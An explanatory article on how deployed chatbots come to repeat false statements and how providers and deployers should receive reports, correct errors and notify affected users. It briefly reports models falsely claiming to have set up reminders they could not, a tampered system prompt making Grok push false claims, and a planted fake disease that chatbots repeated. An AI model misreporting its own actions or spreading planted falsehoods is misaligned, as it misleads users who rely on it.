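# Correcting and retracting false statements made by deployed AI systems

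## How a deployed model comes to repeat a falsehood

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which a company trains on a vast body of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. People ask chatbots about medicine, law, news and other people, and some of the answers are false. Many false answers occur only once. A repeated error is a false statement that a deployed system repeatedly gives to different users, each in a separate private conversation. Correcting it means both stopping it and telling the people who received it.

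A provider is a company that trains a model or offers it to others. A deployer puts a provider's model into its own product or service, as a bank does when it adds an assistant to its website. One company can be both. Either may learn of an error through a report, which is a message that the system states something false.

In an invented example, an assistant receives 40,000 questions a month about the deadline for an appeal. The true deadline is 15 days, but the assistant gives it as 30 in a quarter of its answers. That makes 10,000 false answers a month and 30,000 after three months. Anyone who trusts a false answer and appeals on day 20 is too late. These are counts of answers, not people, since someone who asks twice may receive both deadlines. The error is also easy to miss. If each answer has the same one-in-four chance of being false, an employee who asks the question five times has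 a 24% chance of seeing only correct answers.

### From question to answer

The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its answers. The provider sets them first in pretraining, when the model learns patterns from a large body of text, and then in post-training, when the provider adjusts it to behave as a useful assistant. No single number holds the sentence "the deadline is 30 days", so an engineer cannot delete it as an editor would. The weights also stay fixed until the provider releases a new version, so every model has a date after which it has learned nothing. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, puts the end of that model's reliable knowledge at June 2026.

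Many assistants make up for this with retrieval. When a user asks a question, the assistant fetches documents from the web or the deployer's own files and gives them to the model to answer from. The answer then depends on both the search results and the model's weights.

Operator instructions, also called the system prompt, are text that the provider or deployer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that every conversation in the company's own apps starts with one, and that updates to it do not apply to the API through which other firms use the models. These instructions include facts as well as rules about how the model should respond. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 names one American eating-disorder helpline in place of another that has shut down. An instruction that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog gave the dates when Anthropic suspended and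 restored two models, because those events happened after the training data ended.

Filters are separate programs that check a question or an answer and can block it, add a warning or send the question elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer questions on some topics. Two people using the same product at the same time can therefore get answers from different models.

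### How the same falsehood comes back

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that false answers can arise in pretraining, in post-training or when the model answers. The simplest case is a falsehood in the training text. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Farsi probably brought it into later papers. Given snippets of the original papers, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If so, one shared source spread the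 error to competing companies' models and to successive versions.

A model can also get a fact wrong because its training text states it correctly but too rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudging statements when used as a true-or-false classifier. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate also depends on how rarely they appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the tests companies use to rank models discourage that. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always scored at least as well.

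Guesses of this sort do not always repeat. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, but many questions have only a few plausible ones, so the same error is more likely to recur. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model said 2 or 3 every time, though the answer is 1. A later reasoning model from the same company counted correctly. Legal deadlines also seem to have few plausible wrong answers, because they tend to be round numbers. A model that hasn't reliably learned the true deadline could easily tell thousands of people that it is 30 days.

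A model that retrieves web pages can repeat the errors in them. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog entries and two mock research papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. At least one paper stated that it was invented. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as relatively rare and Google's Gemini was blaming it on blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she was targeting Common Crawl, a source of training data, but she also mentions the chatbots' live connection to the web. The short interval suggests that the chatbots found the material through the live connection,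 though nobody outside the companies can be sure. A peer-reviewed article then cited the invented disease as an emerging condition, which by her account reinforced the chatbots' error.

A bad instruction in the system prompt can affect every conversation at once. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI reversed it. An instruction can also be correct when written and become false later, such as when a helpline closes or a rule changes.

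Filters seldom create falsehoods, but they let many through. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) argues that filters have difficulty catching subtle errors such as fake citations, and that well-meant guardrails sometimes produce falsehoods themselves. If a filter sends some questions to a second model, correcting the first model fixes only part of the product.

Any of these faults could have caused the wrong appeal deadline. The patterns in the last column are expected from how each part works. They can guide an investigation but do not prove a cause.

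| Cause | How it could produce "30 days" | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood in training data | Many web pages give 30 days, perhaps for another kind of appeal | The error survives with retrieval switched off, and may return in a new version |
| Fact learned poorly | The true deadline appears on one or two pages, and 30 is a likely guess | Several wrong answers, with one more common than the rest |
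| Wrong or outdated document | A leaflet from before a rule change is still online | The error follows certain wordings, and the answer may link to the leaflet |
| Bad instruction | The deployer pasted in the deadline for a different procedure | The error starts on the day of the change, in that deployer's product alone |
| Filter | Questions that mention a dispute go to a second model | The error appears only for some topics |

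### Errors that call for different treatment

When a model repeats an error, there is often a single cause that someone can remove, whereas a one-off fabrication misleads one person and can be prevented only by making the model more reliable in general. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language software in general. Systematic errors share a cause, so one fix resolves many failures, while random errors have no common cause. The paper puts fabrications by large language models in neither class, which suggests that the distinction is not always clear.

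In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 16 models while varying the form of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the answer options. On a medical test called Med-HALT, overall accuracy barely moved, yet a typical model changed its answer to more than half the questions when the prompt changed. On TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, the wrong answers mostly stayed the same. When asked a medical question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, one version of Meta's Llama 3 changed its answer from prompt to prompt, while another always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A conventional test would mark both as wrong. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but the distinction between errors that change with the prompt and errors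 that repeat holds for any model.

They measure consistency as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produce the same answer, and they call an answer persistent when that probability is at least 0.8. The appeal-deadline error would not count as persistent by this standard. If three quarters of the wordings yield 15 days and the rest yield 30, two random wordings agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Yet the model gives 10,000 false answers every month. For correction, the number of people who receive the same falsehood is what matters, so an answer that is wrong only some of the time can still be a repeated error.

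Ganesh and colleagues also found that four common automatic detection methods are better at detecting whether a model's answers are consistent than whether they are correct, so a falsehood the model repeats consistently can easily pass. In their experiments, retrieval reduced errors overall but made some constant errors intermittent, because different wordings fetched different documents.

An outdated answer was once true, but it becomes a repeated error if the system keeps giving it as current after the facts change. It then misleads people in the same way as an answer that was never true. People who received the 30-day answer while 30 days was still the rule were told the truth, so nobody owes them a correction.

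Disputed claims differ from false ones. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and when the evidence does not settle a question, there is no definite answer to replace the one the system gave. A system that presents one side of an open dispute as fact is still making an error, but the way to correct it is to describe the dispute.

A speaker lies only if it says something it does not believe. Shao argues that AI systems produce falsehoods without beliefs or any intent to deceive. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) is about whether a speaker must retract an honest assertion that later proves false. People can lie through a chatbot by planting false pages or tampering with its instructions. Whether someone lied affects who is to blame, but a person who missed a deadline because of the falsehood needs the same correction either way.

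### A false article and a false answer

Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong appeal deadline. Every reader sees the same sentence. The editor can find that sentence, correct it online and attach a note, and anyone who returns to the page will see the note.

The chatbot's 30,000 false answers have no such page. Each one is in a private conversation that other users cannot see. One person reads "30 days", another "about a month", and a third a long explanation with the number in the middle. The prompt and model behind the answers can also differ. Anthropic publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, which covers some chats without web search, and users can switch models mid-conversation. The same chatbot's answer may also change from week to week. Futurism reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT had called bixonimania probably made up and then, a few days later, real. So when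 a company tries the question after a complaint and gets the right answer, it has not shown that the complaint was mistaken.

Unlike the newspaper, which cannot know who read a printed copy, the chatbot's provider or deployer may have logs of which account received which words. Retention periods vary. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that using Fable 5 requires accepting a 30-day retention policy, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the features of Claude Opus 5. If a company discovered the deadline error after three months, it would have records of roughly 10,000 of the 30,000 false answers under a 30-day policy, and no records if it retained no data.

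### What a correction is, and whom it serves

A correction replaces a false statement with a true one and tells those affected. A retraction withdraws a statement, with or without a replacement. If the deployer of the appeals assistant knows that 30 days is wrong but is still checking the right figure with its lawyers, it can retract the figure immediately and correct it later. Academic publishers have used both for papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues mention a contested retraction at a Springer Nature journal and a correction from Elsevier, which had first defended the term.

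A correction notice is a published statement of what was false, what is true, whom the error affected and what the company changed. An unannounced fix stops the false answer, but nobody learns that the system had given it. If the deployer quietly removes the old leaflet from its files, the next person to ask gets the right deadline, but the person who asked last week still plans to appeal on day 20.

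Those two people belong to different groups, future users and past users, and a correction may have to serve two more. The first is people the system describes falsely. A man whom a chatbot wrongly calls a convicted fraudster may never have used it, so he may not be on any list of its users, and he is harmed by what other people now believe about him. The second is people who copied the answer, along with their readers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a book about AI and truth in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. Changing the model doesn't correct the printed copies of such a book, and another system can retrieve a web copy or be trained on it.

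## Who owes a correction, and to whom

A lawyer tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then discovers that the limit is 15. Most people would expect him to call her, although he didn't lie. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne et al., 2026) classifies statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true. A lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery, where the comrade they are hunting happens to be. The lawyer's mistake is the reverse, an honest statement that is false, which the paper calls an "erroneous truth".

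Their framework judges each statement at the moment the speaker makes it. *Honest but Wrong*, by the same four researchers, extends the framework to a speaker who later learns the statement was false.

### Honesty that persists

The test case uses the same wrong deadline as the appeals assistant. At step 0, a legal assistant relying on an outdated rule believes the limit is 30 days and tells a client so. By step 1, it has learned that the limit is 15 days. It can then either leave its answer standing or withdraw it by telling the client that the answer is false. The framework makes this withdrawal an option only if the assistant made the statement to this client, now believes it is false, and thinks the client finds it credible.

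Staying silent breaks no ordinary rule of honesty, because such a rule forbids only statements that the speaker doesn't believe when making them. The speaker believed the 30-day answer when giving it, so the answer remains honest. Withdrawing it would also be honest, so the rule permits either choice. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids a speaker from letting someone go on believing a statement that the speaker no longer believes.

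They compare this duty with consequentialism, which permits only the choices with the best total outcome. A missed deadline scores −3, and nothing else affects the score. If the assistant stays silent, the client misses the deadline, so silence scores −3 and withdrawing the statement scores 0. In a variant, the 15-day deadline has already passed when the assistant learns the rule. Both choices then score −3, and consequentialism permits either.

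| Situation | Choice | Honesty when speaking | Persistent honesty | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client can still appeal | Stay silent | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Client can still appeal | Withdraw | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Too late to appeal | Stay silent | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Too late to appeal | Withdraw | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

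The proof shows that the ordinary rule is not enough to require a retraction, but Icard and colleagues add the extra duty without showing that anyone has it. The tie in the too-late case also depends on what they chose to count. A client who learns the truth late might still ask the court for an extension, seek compensation or stop passing the wrong figure to friends. If any of these has some value, consequentialism again requires the withdrawal. But withdrawing has no downside in their example, and a real downside could make silence the better choice.

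Suppose the deployer of the appeals assistant discovers the error after three months and 30,000 false answers. If people ask at a steady rate, each on the day their decision arrives, about 5,000 of those answers are less than 15 days old. A consequentialist who counts only missed deadlines would require messages about those 5,000, while persistent honesty requires messages about all 30,000. Under either view, the deployer should send messages about the 5,000 first.

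### Older rules about taking things back

The philosopher John MacFarlane proposed a retraction rule for assertions in general, which Kneer and Marsili quote in full in *The truth about assertion and retraction*. Roughly, speakers must take back an earlier assertion if it is not true as judged from their present situation. MacFarlane regards the rule as part of what makes a remark an assertion. Unlike the duty of persistent honesty, the rule applies even if the speaker has not changed their mind, so an assistant that never learns the correct deadline breaks MacFarlane's rule but not that duty.

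Kneer and Marsili doubt that people follow such a rule. In one experiment, a man who loved fish sticks at age five no longer likes them twenty years later. Participants disagreed that he must take back his earlier claim that they were delicious. In another, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and an email then shows that he is in Berkeley. Participants thought it appropriate for her to take the remark back, but in a follow-up they did not think she was required to. These results count against MacFarlane's rule for matters of taste and possibility. They are weak evidence about deadlines, because participants did not regard either remark as false when the speaker made it, and nobody stood to lose a legal case by relying on it.

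Lawyers have a stricter rule. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adopt with their own changes, covers what lawyers tell a court. According to the ABA's *Candor in Context* (2016), the rule's first paragraph once barred lawyers only from knowingly making false statements. Since amendments in 2002, it has also barred them from knowingly failing to correct a false statement of material fact or law that they made earlier. The amendments added the same duty that persistent honesty adds to ordinary honesty.

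The rule also has limits that persistent honesty lacks. It covers only material falsehoods. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2013-02* (2013) treats false evidence as material if it could have changed the result, whether or not anyone intended the falsehood. According to the official comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, the duty ends when the case is finally over, because it needs a practical time limit.

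The rules for lawyers also cover deliberate ignorance. The ban on offering false evidence applies only when a lawyer knows the evidence is false, but others can infer that knowledge from the circumstances, and the lawyer "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood". Persistent honesty doesn't cover deliberate ignorance, because a company that never investigates complaints never changes its belief and so never has to retract anything. *Honest but Wrong* leaves the duty to inform oneself to future work. Without such a duty, a company that receives reports of errors could avoid most corrections by not investigating them.

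Rule 3.3 shows that a profession can require people to correct honest mistakes and still keep the duty within workable limits. It does not prove that AI companies owe corrections, because lawyers have special obligations as officers of the court and address one court that they can easily find again.

### Whether the argument fits a chatbot

Persistent honesty depends on what the speaker believes, and a language model may have no beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the idea of belief still helps predict what models do. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. From some of the answers, they estimated a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the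 answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

So speaking of a model's beliefs can be useful. But Smolin and Wilder also found that these beliefs shift as a model reasons, so one running copy may differ from another. The copy that told a user "30 days" has finished its conversation, so if another copy gives the right deadline tomorrow, no single speaker has changed its mind.

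A better reply treats the company as the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that language models cannot make assertions, because the people they talk to cannot sanction them, but that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. On this view, the company makes the assertion through its system, and its staff certainly have beliefs about appeal deadlines. Löhr objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that companies do not control what a learning system says. If a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa wrongly tells someone that the sun is shining, he argues, it makes no sense to blame Amazon. But he accepts that Amazon becomes responsible if the bad behaviour continues for months, so he and his opponents come closest to agreeing about repeated errors.

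Löhr describes that responsibility as liability for a defective product, which a company might meet with a repair or a refund. The duty to tell past users is simpler to justify, because the company knows that its product gave them a false belief that could hurt them, and it can tell them so. This duty doesn't depend on who, if anyone, asserted the falsehood. If a drug company's printer drops a digit from the dose on a label, nobody has asserted the wrong dose, but the company must still warn patients.

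Another objection is that a chatbot usually cannot contact anyone. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, note that a chatbot doesn't run again until the user writes, unless its deployer has given it a tool such as a scheduler. They asked models for things like reminders without providing any such tool or mentioning its absence. Four small open-weight models promised to do what they couldn't, or claimed to have already arranged it, in 45.9% of their answers. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. A chatbot's offer to get in touch if an answer turns out to be wrong may therefore be worthless.

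A chatbot cannot always connect a complaint with its own earlier answer. *Beyond Bullshit* describes a user telling Microsoft's Copilot that an answer from "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot apologised and asked what the topic had been. The company behind a chatbot may have account records, email addresses and a way to show messages in the app. The duty to correct the error passes to whoever has these and knows of the error. If nobody has kept records, no one can owe users individual messages, but the company can still publish a correction notice.

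Persistent honesty applies separately to every listener and every statement, so a widespread error could create millions of duties. Software makes these duties feasible, since a company that used it to deliver 30,000 answers can deliver 30,000 corrections the same way. Finding the false answers in the logs is harder, because their wording varies. Needless messages are also a problem, because people who receive many of them may stop reading. Rule 3.3's limit to material errors helps with both problems. Under that limit, a company would send individual messages about a wrong deadline but not about a miscounted letter in "DEEPSEEK".

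Some users never believed the false answer. *Honest but Wrong* allows for this: if the speaker thinks the listener would not find a statement credible, there is no belief to correct. A user who replied "no, it's 15 days" clearly falls into this group. But a company usually cannot tell who believed an answer, and it would be wrong to assume that nobody did. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that a German court rejected Google's defence that users can check AI summaries for themselves. Sending an unnecessary correction is also less harmful than omitting a needed one, since it wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while the omission can cause someone to miss the chance to appeal.

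### Dividing the duty

Persistent honesty protects the person who received the statement, so it covers past users. Ordinary honesty already protects future users, who have not yet heard the falsehood. If an organisation knows its product gives a wrong deadline and leaves it running, it can no longer call the next wrong answer an honest mistake.

If a chatbot falsely calls a man a fraudster, he is owed a correction because the statement harms him, and the most useful remedy is to tell the people who received it that it was false. A journalist who copies a wrong deadline from a chatbot into an article has made the false statement herself, and she owes her readers a correction once she learns of the error. Telling her is therefore also a way to reach her readers.

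Several organisations may have contributed to the same false answer. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) addresses a similar problem, how to share the burdens of what states owe. She lists several things that can give someone a duty to help, including causing the problem, benefiting from it, having ties to those affected and being able to help. Where one of these does not justify a party's full share, she argues, others can sometimes "top up" the shortfall. Causation alone is a poor guide for AI errors because it can take months to establish where a falsehood came from, whereas it is usually clear on the first day who is able to help. The division below therefore gives each party the tasks it is best placed to do, starting when it learns of the error.

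| Party | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The weights, and the instructions and user records of its own apps | Repair the model, warn the deployers that use it, and tell the users of its own apps |
| Deployer | Its product's instructions, documents and user records | Stop the false answer in its product, tell its users, and report the error to the provider |
| Owner of the false source | The page or document | Correct it visibly, and tell any readers or republishers it can identify |

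These tasks can overlap. For instance, if a deployer has gone out of business, the provider should contact any of the deployer's users it can identify.

### An error that only the provider can repair

Suppose a tenants' charity runs the appeals assistant on another company's model. A volunteer reports that the assistant gave the wrong deadline, and the charity confirms that the limit is 15 days. The error persists after the charity removes its own documents and instructions from the assistant, so the likely cause is the model's weights, which only the provider can change.

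The charity can still stop most of the false answers the same day by putting the correct deadline in its operator instructions. Suppose this cuts the share of false answers from 25% to 1%. At 40,000 questions a month, the assistant would still give 400 false answers, and the charity now knows to expect them. Until the model is reliable, the charity should stop the assistant from answering this question and link to the court's page instead.

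The charity knows who its users are, so it should message past users immediately, starting with the most recent, without waiting for the provider's repair. At 10,000 false answers a month, about 333 more pass the 15-day mark every day. The charity owes users this message even though the provider's model caused the error. Similarly, under Rule 3.3, a lawyer who learns that a client, or a witness the lawyer called, has given false material evidence must act to put it right. Under the rule's comments, the lawyer should seek the client's cooperation privately before going to the court. The charity has no reason to contact the provider first, since waiting would protect the provider at the users' expense. It should write to the provider and to its users on the same day.

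The provider may not know about the error until the charity reports it. Unlike the charity, however, the provider knows which other deployers use the same model. Once it has checked the report, it should warn them without waiting for the repair, so that they can add the correct deadline to their own instructions and contact their users. If the provider ignores the report, the charity can publish a warning, but it cannot reach the users of products it has never heard of. The provider is then responsible for leaving those users misinformed.

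The provider may eventually trace the error to a law firm's old web page. The firm should correct the page and tell any clients who relied on it. It has no way to find the charity's users, and its correction will not change a model already trained on the page.

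## Receiving reports and deciding which errors to act on

The tenants' charity found its error because a volunteer reported it. If her message had said only that the assistant "gets appeals wrong", staff would have had to guess which appeal she meant, what the assistant had told her and when. A good form asks for these details:

| What the report should contain | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| The exact question and any earlier messages in the conversation | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
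| The full answer, with any sources it cited | A cited page may be the cause of the error |
| The date and time | The company may have changed the system since |
| The product, model version and language, and whether web search was on | The same question may get a different answer elsewhere |
| What is true, with evidence | Staff can start checking at once |
| Any date after which it will be too late to act | Some reports cannot wait their turn |
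| A contact address | Staff can ask questions and report the outcome |

Few people know which model version they are using, so the product should automatically fill in the technical details and attach the conversation, with the reporter's consent.

### The channels that providers offer

Google already does part of this for Gemini. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a signed-in user can mark an answer as bad, pick a reason and add a comment. Google attaches the conversation, and trained staff review it. In Workspace, its office software, Google also attaches the documents and emails that the model was using, which could help staff trace a wrong answer to an outdated leaflet. But Google stores reviewed feedback separately from the user's account, for up to three years, and doesn't promise a reply. If staff confirm an error months later, they may be unable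 to tell the person who reported it.

ChatGPT users can report a response by tapping the thumbs-down button and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says this option is for content that may break its terms or the law, and a factual error such as a wrong appeal deadline fits neither description well. The company says its Model Quality team may also review reported websites and filter out unreliable ones, but it doesn't promise to reply to reports.

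People whom ChatGPT describes falsely can use a separate form without an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats in question. A man who hears from a neighbour that ChatGPT called him a fraudster won't have a link unless she shares the chat or he gets the same answer from ChatGPT himself.

The form also offers only removal, although people can request "a correction or removal" under a privacy policy clause archived by ConductAtlas. In an earlier case described by The Decoder, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or delete false information, and OpenAI refused, saying it could not do so without blocking everything about that person. OpenAI reports that it received 76,626 correction requests from users worldwide in 2024 and denied 1,066 of them. These requests cover personal data in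 general, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how the company handles false answers.

### Reproducing an answer that varies

Staff should first look for the original conversation in the logs, which shows what the system told the user even if it now answers differently. If they can't find it, they should ask the same product the exact question repeatedly, using a new conversation each time. If a quarter of answers are false and the attempts are independent, 11 attempts give a 96% chance of seeing the false answer at least once. If one answer in 20 is false, it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance. Showing that a repair has worked requires even larger samples.

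Staff should then reword the question and try other accounts, because users can get different answers, according to the headline of Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. If the false answer never appears, staff should keep the report on file as "not reproduced". If a second, unconnected person reports the same wrong deadline, that is good reason to reopen it.

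Someone also has to decide which answers count as false, since many mix truth and error. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a usable method. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, checked whether each answer started correctly, analysed the claim accurately at any point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was a success, and one that met none was a complete failure. The rest were "muddled", which NPR also counted as failures. One answer from Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting and mentioned no doubt until the sixth paragraph. By the same standard, an answer that opens with "30 days" and mentions a 15-day limit near the end is an error, because many readers will have stopped by then.

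### Establishing the truth and replying

Reproducing an answer shows that the system gives it, but not that it is false. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) lists "ground-truthing", or establishing the right answers, as a separate step from coding the chatbots' responses. A company should also establish the right answer as a separate step. For the appeal deadline, an employee should find the rule itself, check that it applies to this kind of appeal and was in force on the day the system gave the answer, and save a copy. A lawyer should confirm the employee's reading of the rule.

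Another chatbot's agreement is poor evidence. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire in Glasgow. ChatGPT replied that the video matched footage of a fire in Tel Aviv, and gave the street, the date and the Israeli outlet that had first posted it. Such precise details can easily persuade a hurried employee.

Staff should check the whole answer as well as the reported sentence. When Full Fact first asked Grok whether Britain had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, the answer was correctly no, but it included an invented quotation attributed to him. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

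The company should acknowledge a report within a day and write again when it has decided. In the second message, it should say whether staff confirmed the error, could not reproduce it, found the statement true or found it open to dispute. It should also link to the evidence and explain what it will do and how to challenge the decision. This reply is often the first correction anyone receives, and the reporter may already have relied on the false answer or repeated it to others. The reply also leaves a record, which matters if someone later sues and claims that the company ignored a report.

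### What outside testers found, and how companies answered

Users report only the errors they notice. Outside testers look for errors systematically, and their results show how companies respond to detailed evidence.

From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims it was checking, just before publishing its articles and again afterwards. In five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of those six had persisted from before publication. For example, two versions of Gemini still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, while Grok and another version of Gemini used Full Fact's article to answer correctly.

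Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested them. OpenAI made a similar point about its API and added that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. X did not reply about Grok.

The objection has some force, because a consumer app can have different instructions, search tools and filters. A group that tested election answers through developer interfaces acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always match the chatbots' websites. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what answers the website gave beforehand. Developer access also matters because the charity's assistant runs on it, and a correct answer on the provider's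 website doesn't help a tenant who gets a false deadline from the assistant.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports another test, this one about voting, that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned before the US midterm elections. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A company that receives a report in Spanish should therefore test the reported question in Spanish.

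States United, a US democracy organisation, found less serious problems in its test. The chatbots' answers about elections were technically accurate but incomplete, and often did not refer users to an official source.

NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots, and its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading tools repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 it put the figure for 11 chatbots at more than 28%, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 again in May. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its testers also play users who ask leading questions and foreign actors who want propaganda, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

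NewsGuard's most recent audit, from September 2026, examined the sources that chatbots cited. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 election answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. This finding is a reason to check answers, but it is not a count of false ones, because an answer can cite a partisan site and still be true. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

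There is less evidence than these figures suggest that particular errors persist after a company has been told about them. Euronews (2025) reports that the French company Mistral's rate in NewsGuard's audits stayed at 37% for a year, but the audits draw on current news, so the falsehoods may have changed even though the rate did not. Full Fact's five errors persisted after a public article about them, but the companies may not have seen it. A company's failure to respond is easier to document. When the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited ten AI companies to respond to an earlier NewsGuard audit on Russian disinformation, none did.

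Companies sometimes act on specific examples. After the propaganda test, NPR gave Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, and those questions no longer produce a summary. Google said it had updated some of its answers. These changes help future users who type the same questions, but someone who asks in different words may still get a false answer. Neither company told NPR that it had contacted anyone who had already read a false answer.

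### Which errors come first

A busy company will receive more reports than it can investigate at once. The obvious approach is to start with the errors that reach the most people. Suppose one assistant has told 200,000 people that a film came out in 1994 when it came out in 1995, has given 30,000 false answers about the appeal deadline, and has told 20 people that a named man has a conviction for fraud, which he doesn't. Ranking by volume would put the film first, the deadline second and the accusation last.

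Multiplying the number of people by a severity score doesn't reliably fix this. The accusation overtakes the film only if staff rate it more than 10,000 times as severe per person reached, and nobody can estimate such a ratio with confidence. It is better to consider severity first and use volume only to rank errors of similar severity:

1. If the statement is false, could it cost someone their health, liberty, legal rights, reputation or a serious amount of money? If so, the report is urgent. If not, it is routine.
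2. For an urgent report, is there credible evidence that the statement is false? If so, stop the system from making it that day, and finish checking afterwards.
3. Among urgent errors, start with those where each day of delay does the most harm that nobody can undo.
4. For routine errors, confirm the mistake first, then repair the most common ones in the next scheduled update.

| Error | People or answers | Harm if false | Can the company still prevent it? | Certainty | Decision |
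|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal deadline | 30,000 answers | Loss of the right to appeal | Yes, for about 5,000 recent answers and all future ones | High: the court publishes the rule | Urgent: block today, then message the most recent users first |
| Fraud accusation | 20 people | Loss of work and reputation | Yes, while those 20 still believe it | High once staff have checked court records | Urgent: block today, then message all 20 |
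| Film date | 200,000 people | A lost quiz point | Little to prevent | High | Routine: next update |

Blocking a statement is usually quick, so even an employee working alone should block both urgent errors before writing to anyone. Corrections about the deadline should go out first, because more of those answers pass the 15-day mark every day. Corrections of the accusation should follow within hours, because writing to all 20 recipients takes little work and one of them could be the man's employer.

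The voting test supports putting severity first. In it, 13.9% of answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, but Gardner judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. A company that sorted its errors this way before an election would know which ones to fix that week.

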